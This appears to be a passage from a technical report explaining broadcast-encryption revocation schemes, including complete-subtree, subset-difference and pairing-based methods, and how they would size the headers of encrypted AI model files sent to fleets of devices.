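*Prefix Puncturable Signatures with Smaller Signing Key from HIBS* (2026), which uses the same tree to build digital signatures, gives the nodes convenient names. The root's name is empty, a left child's name is its parent's name followed by 0, and a right child's is its parent's name followed by 1. A device's name is its number in binary, and the names of the groups it belongs to are the prefixes of that name.

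To compute a cover, the developer can follow a short procedure called KUNodes, as set out in *Efficient Quantum-resistant Delegable Data Analysis Scheme with Revocation and Keyword Search* (2025):

1. Mark every node on the path from each revoked leaf to the root.
2. Look at the children of each marked node, and put every unmarked child into the cover.
3. If the cover is empty, put the root into it.

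The path from the root to a permitted device starts at a marked node and ends at an unmarked leaf. Everything below an unmarked node is also unmarked, so the path changes from marked to unmarked exactly once. The first unmarked node is the only node on the path that is in the cover, so the device has exactly one usable key. Every node on the path to a revoked device is marked, and no marked node is in the cover, so that device has no usable key.

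The third step is for releases with no revocations, when the cover is empty and one entry under the root's key serves every device. The cover is also empty when the developer has revoked every device, so the procedure as printed would readmit them all. Software that implements the procedure should check for that case separately.

### Eight devices, two of them revoked

Suppose a developer has eight devices, numbered 0 to 7, and thieves have extracted the keys of devices 2 and 5. Device 2 is named 010, so the developer marks 010, 01, 0 and the root. Device 5 is named 101, so the developer also marks 101, 10 and 1.

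The root has two marked children, so it contributes nothing to the cover. Node 0 has one unmarked child, 00, whose group is devices 0 and 1. Node 1 likewise contributes 11, which is devices 6 and 7. Node 01 contributes 011, which is device 3 alone, and node 10 contributes 100, which is device 4 alone. The cover is therefore {0,1}, {3}, {4}, {6,7}, and the artefact is

00, 011, 100, 11, E(L₀₀, K), E(L₀₁₁, K), E(L₁₀₀, K), E(L₁₁, K) ‖ F(K, W)

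| Device | Name | Nodes whose keys it stores | Entry it can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | root, 0, 00, 000 | 00 |
| 1 | 001 | root, 0, 00, 001 | 00 |
| 2 (revoked) | 010 | root, 0, 01, 010 | None |
| 3 | 011 | root, 0, 01, 011 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 | root, 1, 10, 100 | 100 |
| 5 (revoked) | 101 | root, 1, 10, 101 | None |
| 6 | 110 | root, 1, 11, 110 | 11 |
| 7 | 111 | root, 1, 11, 111 | 11 |

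Each device stores four keys, whereas it would store 128 if every possible group of devices had its own key. The header has four entries, compared with six if each permitted device had its own entry. Even if the thieves combine everything they took from devices 2 and 5, they have only the seven keys of the marked nodes, and the header uses none of them.

Device 3 shares three of its four keys with device 2, so from now on it can use only its leaf key. Its owner doesn't need to know this, because the device searches the header for any of its four names and finds 011, where in earlier releases it would have found the root.

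The header's length depends on where the revoked devices are in the tree. If the thieves had taken devices 2 and 3 instead, the cover would have had only two entries, {0,1} and {4,5,6,7}. Of the 28 possible pairs of revoked devices, 16 need four entries, 8 need three and 4 need two.

### Header entries and stored keys

A tree with N leaves has log₂N levels below the root, so each device stores log₂N + 1 keys. This number stays the same no matter how many devices the developer revokes.

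The header takes a little more work. Each revoked leaf has a path of log₂N steps, and each step can leave at most one unmarked subtree hanging off the path. That gives at most r·log₂N entries. The estimate is too high when r is greater than one, because the paths share nodes near the root, and a node with two marked children contributes nothing. The worst case spreads the revoked devices as evenly as possible. The paths then fill the top log₂r levels completely, and below them r separate paths run down the remaining log₂N − log₂r levels, each leaving one subtree per level. The total is

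m ≤ r·log₂(N/r)

Naor and colleagues prove by induction that no arrangement does worse. Suppose the bound holds for trees of depth i, so that r revoked leaves in such a tree need at most r(i − log₂r) entries. A tree of depth i + 1 consists of a root and two trees of depth i. If all the revoked leaves are in one half, the other half adds one entry, and the total is at most r(i − log₂r) + 1, which is no more than r(i + 1 − log₂r). If r₁ of them are in one half and r₂ in the other, the root adds nothing and the total is at most

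r·i − (r₁log₂r₁ + r₂log₂r₂)

The sum in brackets is smallest when r₁ and r₂ are equal, where it equals r(log₂r − 1). The total is therefore at most r(i + 1 − log₂r), which is the bound for depth i + 1. In the example, the bound is 2·log₂(8/2) = 4, so revoking devices 2 and 5 was a worst case.

For a fleet of 2^20 devices, or 1,048,576, each device stores 21 keys and the header grows as follows.

| Devices revoked | Entries with one key per device | Most entries with the tree |
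|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,048,476 | 1,335 |
| 1,000 | 1,047,576 | 10,034 |
| 10,000 | 1,038,576 | 67,122 |

The tree greatly shortens the header when the developer has revoked only a small part of the fleet, which is presumably the normal situation. The header never has more entries than there are permitted devices, because each entry serves at least one. Later schemes shorten the header further by storing more keys in each device.

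The developer can also save entries by placing related devices next to each other. If one customer's 1,024 machines sit on consecutive leaves that fill a complete subtree, revoking all of them takes 10 entries, compared with 10,240 if they were spread evenly over the tree. Naor and colleagues suggest this grouping for revoking all the players of one manufacturer, and it would also help if leaked factory key records exposed a whole product line.

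### From disc players to model files

Nobody appears to have built a tree like this for AI models, but the parts already exist.

When a customer registers a machine, the developer assigns it a leaf and sends it the keys for its path, encrypted so that only the machine's TEE can read them. The licensing scheme in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* has one advantage here, since a TEE can generate its own private key and never reveal it. Many machines share the same tree keys, so the developer must create and deliver them. Naor and colleagues point out that the developer can compute each node's key from a single master secret and the node's name, so it need not store all two million. They also suggest dividing the computation among several servers, because anyone who stole the master secret could decrypt every release ever encrypted under the tree.

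For each release, the developer picks a fresh K, computes the cover and writes the entries into the file, for instance into the signed index that Zhu and colleagues designed. Even a simple search through ten thousand names would take far less time than reading several gigabytes.

Each header is complete in itself, so a machine that has missed five releases can still open the sixth, whatever revocations took place in between. The developer must therefore keep every revoked leaf on the list in all later releases. If a leaf is left out of one release, anyone with its stolen keys could open that release.

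Naor and colleagues also propose a defence against pirates who publish K. The developer encrypts different parts of the content under different keys and puts all of those keys in the header, so that pirates have more to pass on. This may make sense for television, where pirates must keep relaying keys while the programme runs, but it would do little to protect a model. If each of Qwen3-8B's 399 tensors had its own key, the keys would still fit in an email, and a pirate would need to send them only once per release. The developer's header would also become 399 times longer.

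Because a device's keys never change, a thief who extracts them today can also open every earlier release that admitted the device. *On the Security of Group Communication Schemes* (2020) reports that the complete-subtree scheme is secure by the usual definition but fails a stricter one, which the paper calls strong security. This weakness matters less for models than for private messages, since the newest release is usually the one worth stealing.

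Without a further precaution, a customer whose machine has been revoked could collect the new artefacts, then register another machine and use its keys to open them all. Naor and colleagues prevent this by treating every unassigned leaf as revoked. If the developer assigns leaves in order, the unassigned ones form one continuous block at the end of the tree, and excluding them counts as at most log₂N extra revocations. However, an honest owner who receives a new leaf because somebody cloned the old machine cannot open the current release with it, so the developer must send a small extra header entry that wraps the same K for the new leaf.

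The names in the header are public, so anyone can work out which leaves the developer has revoked. A thief who knows the number of a stolen device can tell that its keys have been revoked without trying them.

### Connected sensors and the limits of immediate revocation

*JEDI* (Kumar, Hu and colleagues, 2019) also applies the complete-subtree method to networks of small connected devices. It is an encryption system for buildings full of sensors, where each sensor encrypts its readings for a location and a time without knowing who will read them. People receive keys for part of the building and a limited period, and can pass on narrower keys to others.

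They prefer to revoke a key by issuing it for a short period and not renewing it, so a revoked key keeps working until that period ends.

Kumar and colleagues argue that any scheme that avoids this wait has unavoidable drawbacks. The holder of a revoked key can still use it to open anything encrypted in the same way as before. Either an intermediary must alter the encrypted messages so that the key no longer opens them, or the sender must know about the revocation and encrypt differently. The first option requires trusting the intermediary and controlling how messages travel. The second requires every sensor to have an up-to-date list of revoked keys. JEDI takes the second option, and uses the tree because senders then need to know only whose keys have been revoked, not everyone who is still permitted.

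That second drawback is minor for an AI developer, because the developer is the only sender, already keeps the list, and encrypts a release only once every few weeks or months. An intermediary, such as a download server that re-encrypts the file for each customer, cannot help a machine that gets its files on a USB stick.

JEDI changes the tree in two ways. First, it uses identity-based encryption, a form of public-key encryption in which a node's name serves as its public key, so a sensor can encrypt to any node without storing secrets or a directory of two public keys per device. Second, each person's key covers a range of neighbouring leaves, and the holder can pass on part of that range. Revoking the range shuts out the holder and everyone who received part of it. A company that buys a model for its factories could similarly receive a block of leaves and give keys to its own machines without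 asking the developer about each one.

Kumar and colleagues measured encryption and decryption times on a tree of 65,536 leaves, shared among 2,048 users with 32 leaves each. With a long revocation list, encrypting one message took about half a second on a laptop and five seconds on a Raspberry Pi. Decryption took almost no longer than without revocation, because the receiver still opens only one entry. Most of the added time comes from the identity-based encryption, which a developer could avoid by wrapping K with an ordinary block cipher. Even at JEDI's speeds, a few seconds per release would hardly matter.

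Two of JEDI's optimizations would also work for models. A sensor repeats the computationally intensive step only when the place, the hour or the revocation list changes, and otherwise reuses the same symmetric key. JEDI also drops revoked keys from the list once they expire, since they no longer work. A developer could shorten the header in the same way by giving device keys expiry dates. Kumar and colleagues expected expiry to handle most cases and the tree to handle unexpected ones, such as an employee suddenly changing jobs.

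Ou and Yang (2026), in *WebAssembly Based Portable and Secure Sensor Interface for Internet of Things*, adopted JEDI's revocation scheme for software that lets several users share the sensors on one small board. They arrange the tree by organisation and location, so a user's place in it reflects where that person works. In their example, when a user loses her key, the board finds her leaf and encrypts its next readings for the subtrees that hold everyone else. The board also watches for expired keys and revokes their leaves. Ou and Yang report that running the software in its protective sandbox delays sensor readings by 6%, but this figure does not measure revocation.

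## Subset-difference revocation and its successors

In a fleet of 2^20 devices, the complete-subtree method needs 20 header entries to revoke a single device. Its groups are all whole subtrees, so the developer has to cover the remaining devices with subtrees of 1, 2, 4 devices and so on, up to 524,288. The subset-difference method, which Naor and colleagues described in the same paper, needs one entry, but each device stores 211 secrets instead of 21.

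Later cryptographers shortened the list of secrets, removed the sender's need for a master secret, or made the header's size almost independent of the number of revoked devices. They designed these schemes for broadcasts, discs and group messages, not AI model files.

### Groups with a piece cut out

The devices are again the leaves of a binary tree, with the same names as before. For a node i and a node j below it, the subset difference S(i, j) is the group of every device under i except those under j. With eight devices, S(0, 010) contains devices 0, 1 and 3, because devices 0 to 3 are under node 0 and 010 is device 2.

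Almost every group from the complete-subtree method is still available. For instance, the devices under node 00 are those under its parent, 0, minus those under its sibling, 01. Only the whole fleet cannot be described this way, so the developer adds a special group for releases with no revocations.

The tree now offers far more groups. In a fleet of eight, each device belongs to 17 of them, compared with four in the complete-subtree method. In a fleet of 2^20, each belongs to about 4.2 million. Having more groups to choose from shortens the header, but a device that stored a separate 16-byte key for every group would need 67 MB of protected storage.

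### Finding the cover

The developer begins as before, by marking every node on the path from each revoked leaf to the root. The marked nodes form a smaller tree, T, whose leaves are the revoked devices. The developer then repeats these steps until T has only one leaf:

1. Pick two leaves of T, a and b, whose lowest common ancestor v has no other leaf of T below it.
2. Let a′ be the child of v on the way to a. If a′ and a are different nodes, add S(a′, a) to the cover. Do the same for b.
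3. Delete everything below v from T, so that v becomes a leaf.

If the remaining leaf is some node a below the root, the developer adds S(root, a).

Suppose thieves have again extracted the keys of devices 2 and 5. The leaves of T are 010 and 101, which meet at the root. The root's children on the way to them are 0 and 1, so the cover consists of S(0, 010), which is {0,1,3}, and S(1, 101), which is {4,6,7}. The root is now the only node left in T, and the developer stops. If L(i, j) is the key of group S(i, j), the artefact is

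(0, 010), (1, 101), E(L(0, 010), K), E(L(1, 101), K) ‖ F(K, W)

The complete-subtree header needed four entries for the same two revocations.

If the thieves later take device 3 as well, the developer starts with 010 and 011, which meet at 01. Both are children of 01, so they add nothing to the cover. Node 01 becomes a leaf of T, and the developer can treat devices 2 and 3 as one block. Nodes 01 and 101 then meet at the root and contribute {0,1} and {4,6,7}, so the cover still has only two entries after three revocations.

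The cover has one group for each unbranched stretch of T. The path from a permitted device up to the root joins T at a node with only one marked child, because the device is below the other child. That node is therefore on an unbranched stretch, and the device belongs to that stretch's group and no other.

The same procedure gives the maximum length of the header. Each round adds at most two groups and leaves T with one leaf fewer, so r revoked devices take r − 1 rounds. The last remaining leaf may add one more group, which gives

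m ≤ 2(r − 1) + 1 = 2r − 1

The size of the fleet has dropped out of the formula. Naor and colleagues also estimated the average for devices revoked at random. A stretch whose top node has k revoked devices beneath it produces a group only if all k are on the same side of that node, which has a probability of at most 1/2^(k−1). There can be at most r/k such stretches for each k, so the expected number of groups is at most

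Σ (r/k) · 1/2^(k−1) ≤ 2r · ln 2 ≈ 1.38r

In the paper's simulations, the subset-difference method needed an average of about 1.25r entries to revoke r devices. Of the 28 possible pairs of revoked devices in the eight-device fleet, 4 need one entry, 16 need two and 8 need three. The average is 2.1, compared with 3.4 for the complete-subtree method.

For a fleet of 2^20 devices, the number of entries is as follows.

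| Devices revoked | Complete subtree, at most | Subset difference, at most | Subset difference, typical for random revocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,335 | 199 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10,034 | 1,999 | 1,250 |
| 10,000 | 67,122 | 19,999 | 12,500 |

Revoking a whole block also takes fewer entries. If a customer's 1,024 machines fill a complete subtree, the developer can shut them all out with one entry instead of ten by treating the top of that subtree as a single revoked leaf. Naor and colleagues give the example of DVD-Audio, which reserves 3 MB for the header. They estimated that its existing system, CPRM, could revoke about 10,000 devices in that space, and that subset difference could revoke up to 250,000. They credit part of this improvement to block revocation.

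### Millions of keys from 211 labels

A device avoids storing millions of keys by computing them from a smaller number of secrets. It does this with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that nobody can feasibly distinguish from random. The generator G triples the length of its input, and G_L, G_M and G_R are the left, middle and right thirds of its output.

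The developer draws an independent random label for each node i that has devices below it, and uses it to derive a label for every node under i. If a node has label s, its left child gets G_L(s) and its right child gets G_R(s). A node therefore has a different label for each of its ancestors. The key L(i, j) is G_M applied to the label that j gets from i.

In the example, if the developer gives node 0 the label s, node 01 gets G_R(s), node 010 gets G_L(G_R(s)), and the key for devices 0, 1 and 3 is

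L(0, 010) = G_M(G_L(G_R(s)))

Anyone who has a node's label can compute the labels of all the nodes below it, but G cannot be run backwards, so the label reveals nothing useful about the nodes above. The developer can therefore give each device just a few labels. For each node i above the device, the device receives the labels of the nodes that hang just off the path from i down to it. The four devices under node 0 receive the following labels from s.

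| Device | Labels it stores | How it reaches the key for {0,1,3} |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01 and 001 | From 01 to 010, then the middle third |
| 1 | 01 and 000 | From 01 to 010, then the middle third |
| 2 (revoked) | 00 and 011 | It cannot |
| 3 | 00 and 010 | The middle third of 010 |

A node k levels above a device contributes k labels, and the device also stores the key for the whole fleet. The total is

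1 + (1 + 2 + … + log₂N) = (log₂N)²/2 + (log₂N)/2 + 1

This is 7 for eight devices and 211 for 2^20. At 16 bytes each, 211 secrets take up 3.4 KB.

To open a release, the device finds its group in the header, applies G at most about log₂N times to get the group's key, and decrypts one entry. Twenty or so runs of a fast generator take negligible time compared with decrypting gigabytes of weights.

### Why an excluded device cannot compute the key

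A device may be outside S(i, j) because it is not under i. The developer never gave such a device anything computed from i's label, so it has no information about L(i, j).

Otherwise the device is under j, as device 2 is in the example. To compute L(i, j), it would need the label of j or of some node between i and j. Those nodes are all on its own path, but it received labels only for nodes off that path.

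Pooling secrets from several devices does not help thieves either. Thieves who took the secrets of every device under j would have the labels that hang off the path from i to j, plus the labels of j's two children. The children's labels are the left and right thirds of G's output on j's label, and L(i, j) is the middle third. The thieves could recognise the middle third only if they could tell G's output from random strings.

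The developer does not use j's label as the key because thieves with the labels of both children could check a guess at j's label by running G on it and comparing the outer thirds of the output with the labels they have. They cannot check a guess at the middle third this way.

The group keys therefore meet the security condition of the subset-cover framework as long as G is secure. The complete-subtree method doesn't need this assumption, but the assumption is mild, since developers already make similar ones when they encrypt the weights with a stream cipher.

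The scheme needs some such assumption. If the keys were independent, excluding any single chosen device with one entry would require every device to store N − 1 keys, one for each other device that the developer might revoke. More generally, Naor and colleagues cite a bound by Luby and Staddon, which implies that if r devices are revoked with at most r independently keyed entries, some device must store on the order of N/r³ keys.

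### Storing fewer labels

A laptop can store 3.4 KB, but a cheap microcontroller may have little protected memory. Naor and colleagues suggest leaving out the groups whose upper node is near the root, which in effect splits the fleet into several smaller trees. With 32 trees of 32,768 devices each, a device stores about 120 labels and the header grows by at most 32 entries.

Halevy and Shamir (2002), in *The LSD Broadcast Encryption Scheme*, introduced layered subset difference, which reduces storage further. As Dodis and Fazio, in *Public Key Broadcast Encryption for Stateless Receivers*, explain, it relies on the fact that a developer can split any subset difference at any node k between i and j:

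S(i, j) = S(i, k) ∪ S(k, j)

The developer divides the levels of the tree into layers and keeps only the groups whose two nodes are in the same layer or whose upper node is on a boundary between layers. If the usual cover contains any other group, the developer splits it into two entries at the first boundary below its upper node, so the header at most doubles. Storage falls from the order of (log N)² to (log N)^1.5.

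For 2^20 devices with a boundary every five levels, the nodes on boundaries contribute 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 labels. The nodes inside each of the four layers contribute 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, or 40 in total. With the key for the whole fleet, each device stores 91 secrets instead of 211. A more general version reduces storage to the order of (log N)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, but lengthens the header by a factor of about 1/ε. In *Concrete Analysis and Trade-Offs for the (Complete Tree) Layered Subset Difference Broadcast*, Bhattacherjee and Sarkar later proposed other ways to place the layers, which balance storage and header length differently.

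A developer would hardly notice the difference on a machine that can run a language model. Layering makes more sense for sensors and appliances that run very small models, though the longer header takes up a larger share of a smaller file.

### Encrypting without the master secret

In the schemes described so far, whoever writes the header needs the device secrets or the master secret they are derived from. The computer that prepares releases is therefore a valuable target. With public-key encryption, that computer could write headers using only public information, and the developer could keep the master secret offline except when registering devices.

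The simplest way to make these methods public-key is to publish one public key for each group of devices. For N devices, Naor and colleagues put the number of keys at 2N − 1 for the complete-subtree method and on the order of N log N for subset difference. With 2^20 devices, subset difference has about 40 million groups. Identity-based encryption, which JEDI uses, removes the need for this long list in the complete-subtree method. It isn't enough for subset difference, where devices also have to derive millions of private keys from a few stored ones.

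Dodis and Fazio solved both problems with hierarchical identity-based encryption, in which the holder of a private key can create private keys for every name below its own. They name S(i, j) by writing i's name, then the path from i to j one bit at a time, and finally the digit 2. The private keys along the path replace the labels. The final 2 serves the same purpose as the middle third, because it names an extra child of j that is not a node of the tree. A device with a key for j or for a node between i and j can create that child's key, but a device with keys only for nodes below j cannot.

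The public key then has a fixed size, the number of secrets in each device stays on the order of (log N)², and the header has at most 2r − 1 ciphertexts. But in the only full hierarchical scheme available at the time, a ciphertext's length grew with the depth of the name. This cancelled the saving in header length, and Dodis and Fazio judged the public-key complete-subtree method slightly preferable. Cryptographers have since built hierarchical schemes with constant-length ciphertexts, which restore the short header but make the keys in each device longer.

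Dodis and Fazio also point out that no subset-cover scheme can meet the strongest standard definition of security against attackers who submit altered ciphertexts. Each device opens only one of several independent entries, so an attacker can alter another entry without that device noticing. For a model file, the developer can largely solve this problem by signing the header along with the rest of the index, provided that the loader checks the signature before decrypting anything.

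### Constant-size headers from pairings

*Collusion Resistant Broadcast Encryption with Short Ciphertexts and Private Keys* (Boneh, Gentry and Waters, 2005) drops the tree. The header has two group elements, however many devices the developer has revoked, and each device's private key is a single group element.

The scheme uses a pairing, a function e that multiplies exponents nobody can see: e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). The developer draws secret numbers α and γ and publishes v = g^γ together with a list of powers, g_i = g^(α^i), for every i from 1 to 2N except N + 1. Device i receives the secret d_i = g_i^γ. For a release to the set S of permitted devices, the developer draws a random number t and computes

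C₀ = g^t

C₁ = (v · ∏ g_(N+1−j))^t, multiplying over every j in S

K = e(g_(N+1), g)^t

The header is C₀ and C₁. The developer does not need the missing power to compute K, since e(g_(N+1), g) equals e(g_N, g_1).

A permitted device i starts by computing e(g_i, C₁). Pairing with g_i adds i to the index of each power in C₁, so the factor for device j involves g_(N+1−j+i). For j = i this is g_(N+1), and the factor is exactly K. The device computes the other factors from C₀ and the published powers and removes them, then uses d_i to remove the part that comes from v. If the developer has revoked device i, C₁ has no factor for it and K does not appear. The device also cannot get K directly from the published powers, because they omit g_(N+1).

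The two-element header doesn't include S, which a device needs to decrypt, so the artefact must also list either the permitted or the revoked devices. Naor and colleagues show that no scheme can avoid this. Someone with every device's secrets could test which secrets open the file, so the header must encode the set of revoked devices. For 1,000 revoked devices out of 2^20, that takes at least 11,470 bits, or 1.4 KB.

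The public key is also long, at 2N + 1 group elements. For 2^20 devices and 48 bytes per element, a plausible size for current pairings, it is about 100 MB. An offline device needs a copy because the powers it uses depend on which devices the developer has revoked. With 1,000 devices revoked, the scheme would shorten each header by a few tens of kilobytes but add about 100 MB to each device.

As a compromise, Boneh and colleagues divide the devices into about √N blocks that share one list of powers. For 2^20 devices, the public key then has 3,072 elements and the header has 1,025. The header is that long even when the developer has revoked only one device, so subset difference typically needs fewer entries until the developer has revoked about 800.

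Decryption takes longer too. A device multiplies together one element for almost every permitted device, which means about a million operations in a large fleet. It needs only about r operations if the developer precomputes the product for the full fleet and stores it on the device. Luo proves in *Ad Hoc Broadcast, Trace, and Revoke* that some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable, since in any secure broadcast encryption scheme the ciphertext length multiplied by the decryption time must grow at least in proportion to the number of recipients. This bound must be for the worst choice of recipients, because subset difference does far better when the developer has revoked only a few devices. The bound matters for services that send to arbitrary subsets of their users, but much less for a developer excluding a few stolen machines.

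The security proof is also weaker than the one for the tree schemes. Boneh and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses which devices to attack before seeing the public key, whereas the proof for the tree schemes also covers attackers who choose devices as they go. Boneh and colleagues also rely on an assumption about pairings that involves the whole published list of powers, and such assumptions become less secure as the list gets longer.

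### Devices that generate their own keys

In the tree schemes and the pairing-based one, the developer creates the devices' secrets, so a leak of its records could expose them all. Distributed broadcast encryption avoids this risk by letting each device generate its own private key and publish only a public key.

*Adaptively Secure Distributed Broadcast Encryption with Linear-Size Public Parameters* (Lee, 2025) describes a system in which a trusted party first publishes common parameters for a fixed maximum number of devices. Each device picks a position, generates its key pair and puts the public key in a directory. The sender combines the public keys of the permitted devices into a header of constant size, which each permitted device opens with its own private key and the others' public keys.

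Lee's scheme improves on earlier ones mainly in its security proof, which covers attackers who choose their targets as they go and relies on assumptions that do not become stronger as the fleet grows. However, the scheme requires pairing groups whose order is the product of three primes, and such groups generally need much larger elements.

*Adaptive Chosen-Ciphertext Security of Distributed Broadcast Encryption* (Lee, 2025) adds protection against attackers who submit altered ciphertexts and observe how devices respond, which earlier distributed schemes lacked. It also reduces the number of pairings needed to check a new device's public key, from a number proportional to the size of the fleet in earlier schemes to a constant. This check matters because a device's owner could publish a malformed key to interfere with everyone else's decryption.

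In both of Lee's schemes, each device's public key grows in proportion to the maximum number of devices. A directory of these keys would hold around a million group elements for 1,000 machines, which is manageable, but around a trillion for a million machines. An offline device cannot look anything up in the directory, so the artefact would have to include whatever the device needs from it. These schemes therefore seem better suited to a company with a few thousand machines than to a consumer product.

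Luo's scheme needs no common parameters, and devices can use their existing ordinary public keys. The header can be constant in size, although decryption time then grows with the number of recipients. The scheme relies on functional encryption for general circuits, which is closely related to program obfuscation and which nobody has yet made efficient enough for everyday use. Luo also points out that simply encrypting K separately for each recipient uses the least storage, communication and computing in total. For a few hundred industrial machines, a developer might reasonably use that method.

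### Sizes, assumptions and quantum attackers

In the table, N is the number of devices in the fleet and r is the number revoked. The header sizes for the pairing-based, distributed and functional-encryption schemes leave out the list of permitted or revoked devices.

| Scheme | Header | Secrets in each device | Public data | What security relies on | Withstands a quantum attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
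| Subset difference (Naor and colleagues) | At most 2r − 1 wrapped keys | (log₂N)²/2 + (log₂N)/2 + 1 | None | Symmetric ciphers and a pseudorandom generator | Yes, with long enough keys |
| Layered subset difference (Halevy and Shamir) | At most 4r − 2 wrapped keys | Order of (log N)^1.5 | None | The same | Yes, with long enough keys |
| Public-key subset difference (Dodis and Fazio) | At most 2r − 1 ciphertexts, each up to order of log N elements in the original version | Order of (log N)² | Constant | Hierarchical identity-based encryption, originally built from pairings | Not in the original version |
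| Pairing-based (Boneh and colleagues) | 2 elements | 1 element | 2N + 1 elements | Decision BDHE, an assumption about pairings that grows with N | No |
| Pairing-based, balanced (Boneh and colleagues) | About √N elements | 1 element | About 3√N elements | Decision BDHE, for a shorter list | No |
| Distributed, fixed assumptions (Lee) | Constant | Constant | Order of N, plus order of N for each device | Subgroup decision assumptions | No |
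| Distributed, altered ciphertexts (Lee) | Constant | Constant | Order of N, plus order of N for each device | An assumption about pairings that grows with N | No |
| No common parameters (Luo) | Constant | One ordinary private key | One ordinary public key for each device | Functional encryption for general circuits | Depends on the functional encryption |

A large enough quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm to recover the hidden exponents that pairing-based schemes depend on. An attacker could then read K from the header of any such release, including headers saved years earlier. Tree schemes that use only symmetric cryptography are much less vulnerable. The best known general attack on them, Grover's algorithm, reduces the work of guessing a 128-bit key to about 2^64 steps. Using 256-bit keys would raise this to about 2^128 steps and, in a fleet of 2^20 devices, increase each device's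 storage from 3.4 KB to 6.8 KB.

Lattice problems are the usual basis for public-key encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Dodis and Fazio's construction works with any hierarchical identity-based scheme, so a developer could use one built on lattices, though the ciphertexts would be much longer. Lee identifies a scheme by Champion and Wu as the first lattice-based one for devices that generate their own keys. So far, its security proof covers only attackers who choose their targets in advance and never submit altered ciphertexts.

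A developer who uses symmetric subset difference must also protect the labels during delivery. If the developer sends them to a new device under RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, an attacker who records the exchange could decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists. Because the labels never change, the attacker could then open every release that admits that device. The developer can avoid this risk by loading the labels at the factory or by encrypting them with a lattice-based scheme such as ML-KEM, a US standard since 2024.

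## How revocation adds to the size of a model file

A half-megabyte header would make no practical difference to a language model, but it would be much larger than the model in a small sensor. Suppose a developer has revoked r = 10,000 devices, just under 1%, in a fleet of N = 2^20 (1,048,576). Suppose also that each header entry takes 24 bytes: 16 for the encrypted model key K and 8 for the name of the group that can decrypt it. Eight bytes is enough because a subset-difference group needs two node names of 21 bits each.

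All the sizes below come from arithmetic, not from measurements.

### One fleet under each scheme

| Scheme | Entries | Header | Secrets in each device |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key per device | 1,038,576 | 24.9 MB | 1 key, 16 bytes |
| Complete subtree | At most 67,122 | 1.6 MB | 21 keys, 336 bytes |
| Layered subset difference | At most 39,998 | 960 KB | 91 secrets, 1,456 bytes |
| Subset difference | At most 19,999 | 480 KB | 211 secrets, 3,376 bytes |
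| Subset difference, random revocations | About 12,500 | 300 KB | 211 secrets, 3,376 bytes |
| Pairing-based, balanced | 1,025 elements | 49 KB, plus at least 10 KB to list the revoked devices | 48 bytes, plus 147 KB of public data |

Moving from complete subtree to subset difference makes each release up to 1.1 MB smaller but requires each device to store another 3 KB of secrets. The device can keep these secrets, called labels, in ordinary storage, encrypted under one 16-byte key that secure hardware protects, and decrypt them inside the TEE when a release arrives.

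The 24-byte figure is slightly low because RFC 3394, a standard method for encrypting one key under another, adds an 8-byte integrity check. This would bring the largest subset-difference header to 640 KB, though a developer who signs the whole header can leave the check out. Using 256-bit model keys as a precaution against quantum computers would bring the header to 800 KB. Public-key packages take up far more space. The *Tessera* design would need one 256-byte RSA package for each permitted chip, or 266 MB in total.

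### A large model, an update and a tiny model

The developer cares about the header's size relative to the rest of the file. A 4 GB file holds about eight billion weights at four bits each, a common size for a language model on a laptop. A minor update that changes 2–5% of the weights, the range given in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, would be 80 to 200 MB. The 100 KB model is an assumed example of what might run on a microcontroller, such as a program that listens for one spoken word.

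| Header | 4 GB model | 200 MB update | 80 MB update | 100 KB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key per device, 24.9 MB | 0.6% | 12% | 31% | 249 times the model |
| Complete subtree, 1.6 MB | 0.04% | 0.8% | 2% | 16 times the model |
| Subset difference, 480 KB | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.8 times the model |

The positions of the changed weights would make the updates somewhat larger, so the header's share would be smaller than the table shows.

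With a million devices, even one key per device adds only 25 MB to the 4 GB model, so a developer could reasonably use that method instead of a tree. It is simpler, and no two devices share a key. A tree becomes necessary as the fleet grows. With 2^27 devices (134 million) and the same 10,000 revoked, one key per device would add 3.2 GB, nearly the size of the model, while complete subtree would add at most 3.3 MB. Subset difference would still add at most 480 KB, because its limit depends only on the number of revoked devices.

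Revocation is hardest for the tiny model, because the header is nearly five times the size of the model under the best tree scheme. The pairing-based header would be smaller than the model, but each device would need 147 KB of public data and have to calculate pairings, which is demanding for a chip that runs a 100 KB model.

Any scheme would add at least 10 KB to this model file, a tenth of the model's size, because encoding which 10,000 devices are revoked takes that much space.

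### When space limits coverage

If the developer lets the header take up 1% of the file, the 4 GB model has 40 MB for the header, enough for 1.67 million entries. The fleet has fewer devices than that, so space does not limit revocation coverage. Coverage depends on whether the developer knows which devices to revoke.

An 80 MB update would have room for 33,333 entries. With the subset difference method, that is enough to revoke any 16,667 devices, or about 26,700 if they are scattered at random. The 100 KB model would have room for 41 entries, enough to revoke any 21 devices. If the developer knows of 10,000 compromised copies of the 100 KB model, each with its own keys, a release could shut out about 0.2% of them. A header as large as the model would raise this to about 21%.

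Some formats reserve a fixed amount of space for revocation, as DVD-Audio does with its 3 MB. A model developer should expect to revoke fewer devices in that space than the 250,000 that Naor and colleagues estimated for disc players. At 24 bytes an entry, 3 MB holds 125,000 entries, enough to revoke any 62,500 devices or about 100,000 randomly chosen ones. The estimate for discs works out to about 12 bytes per revoked player, partly because of block revocation and probably also because of shorter keys.

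A model file doesn't itself limit the size of its header, but the device might. Firmware that reserves a fixed area for the header, or loads all of it into memory at once, sets a maximum size that the developer cannot raise after shipping. Reading the header as a stream avoids this limit, because the device needs to keep only the one entry it can open.

### Shorter entries

Naor and colleagues describe a way to shorten the entries, which they call prefix truncation. The developer puts one random block U in the header, and each entry becomes

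[first |K| bits of E(L, U)] ⊕ K

where |K| is the length of K in bits and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. A device that knows L computes E(L, U), cuts it to length and recovers K. The entry is then only as long as K, whereas an ordinary block cipher would round it up to a full block of 16 bytes.

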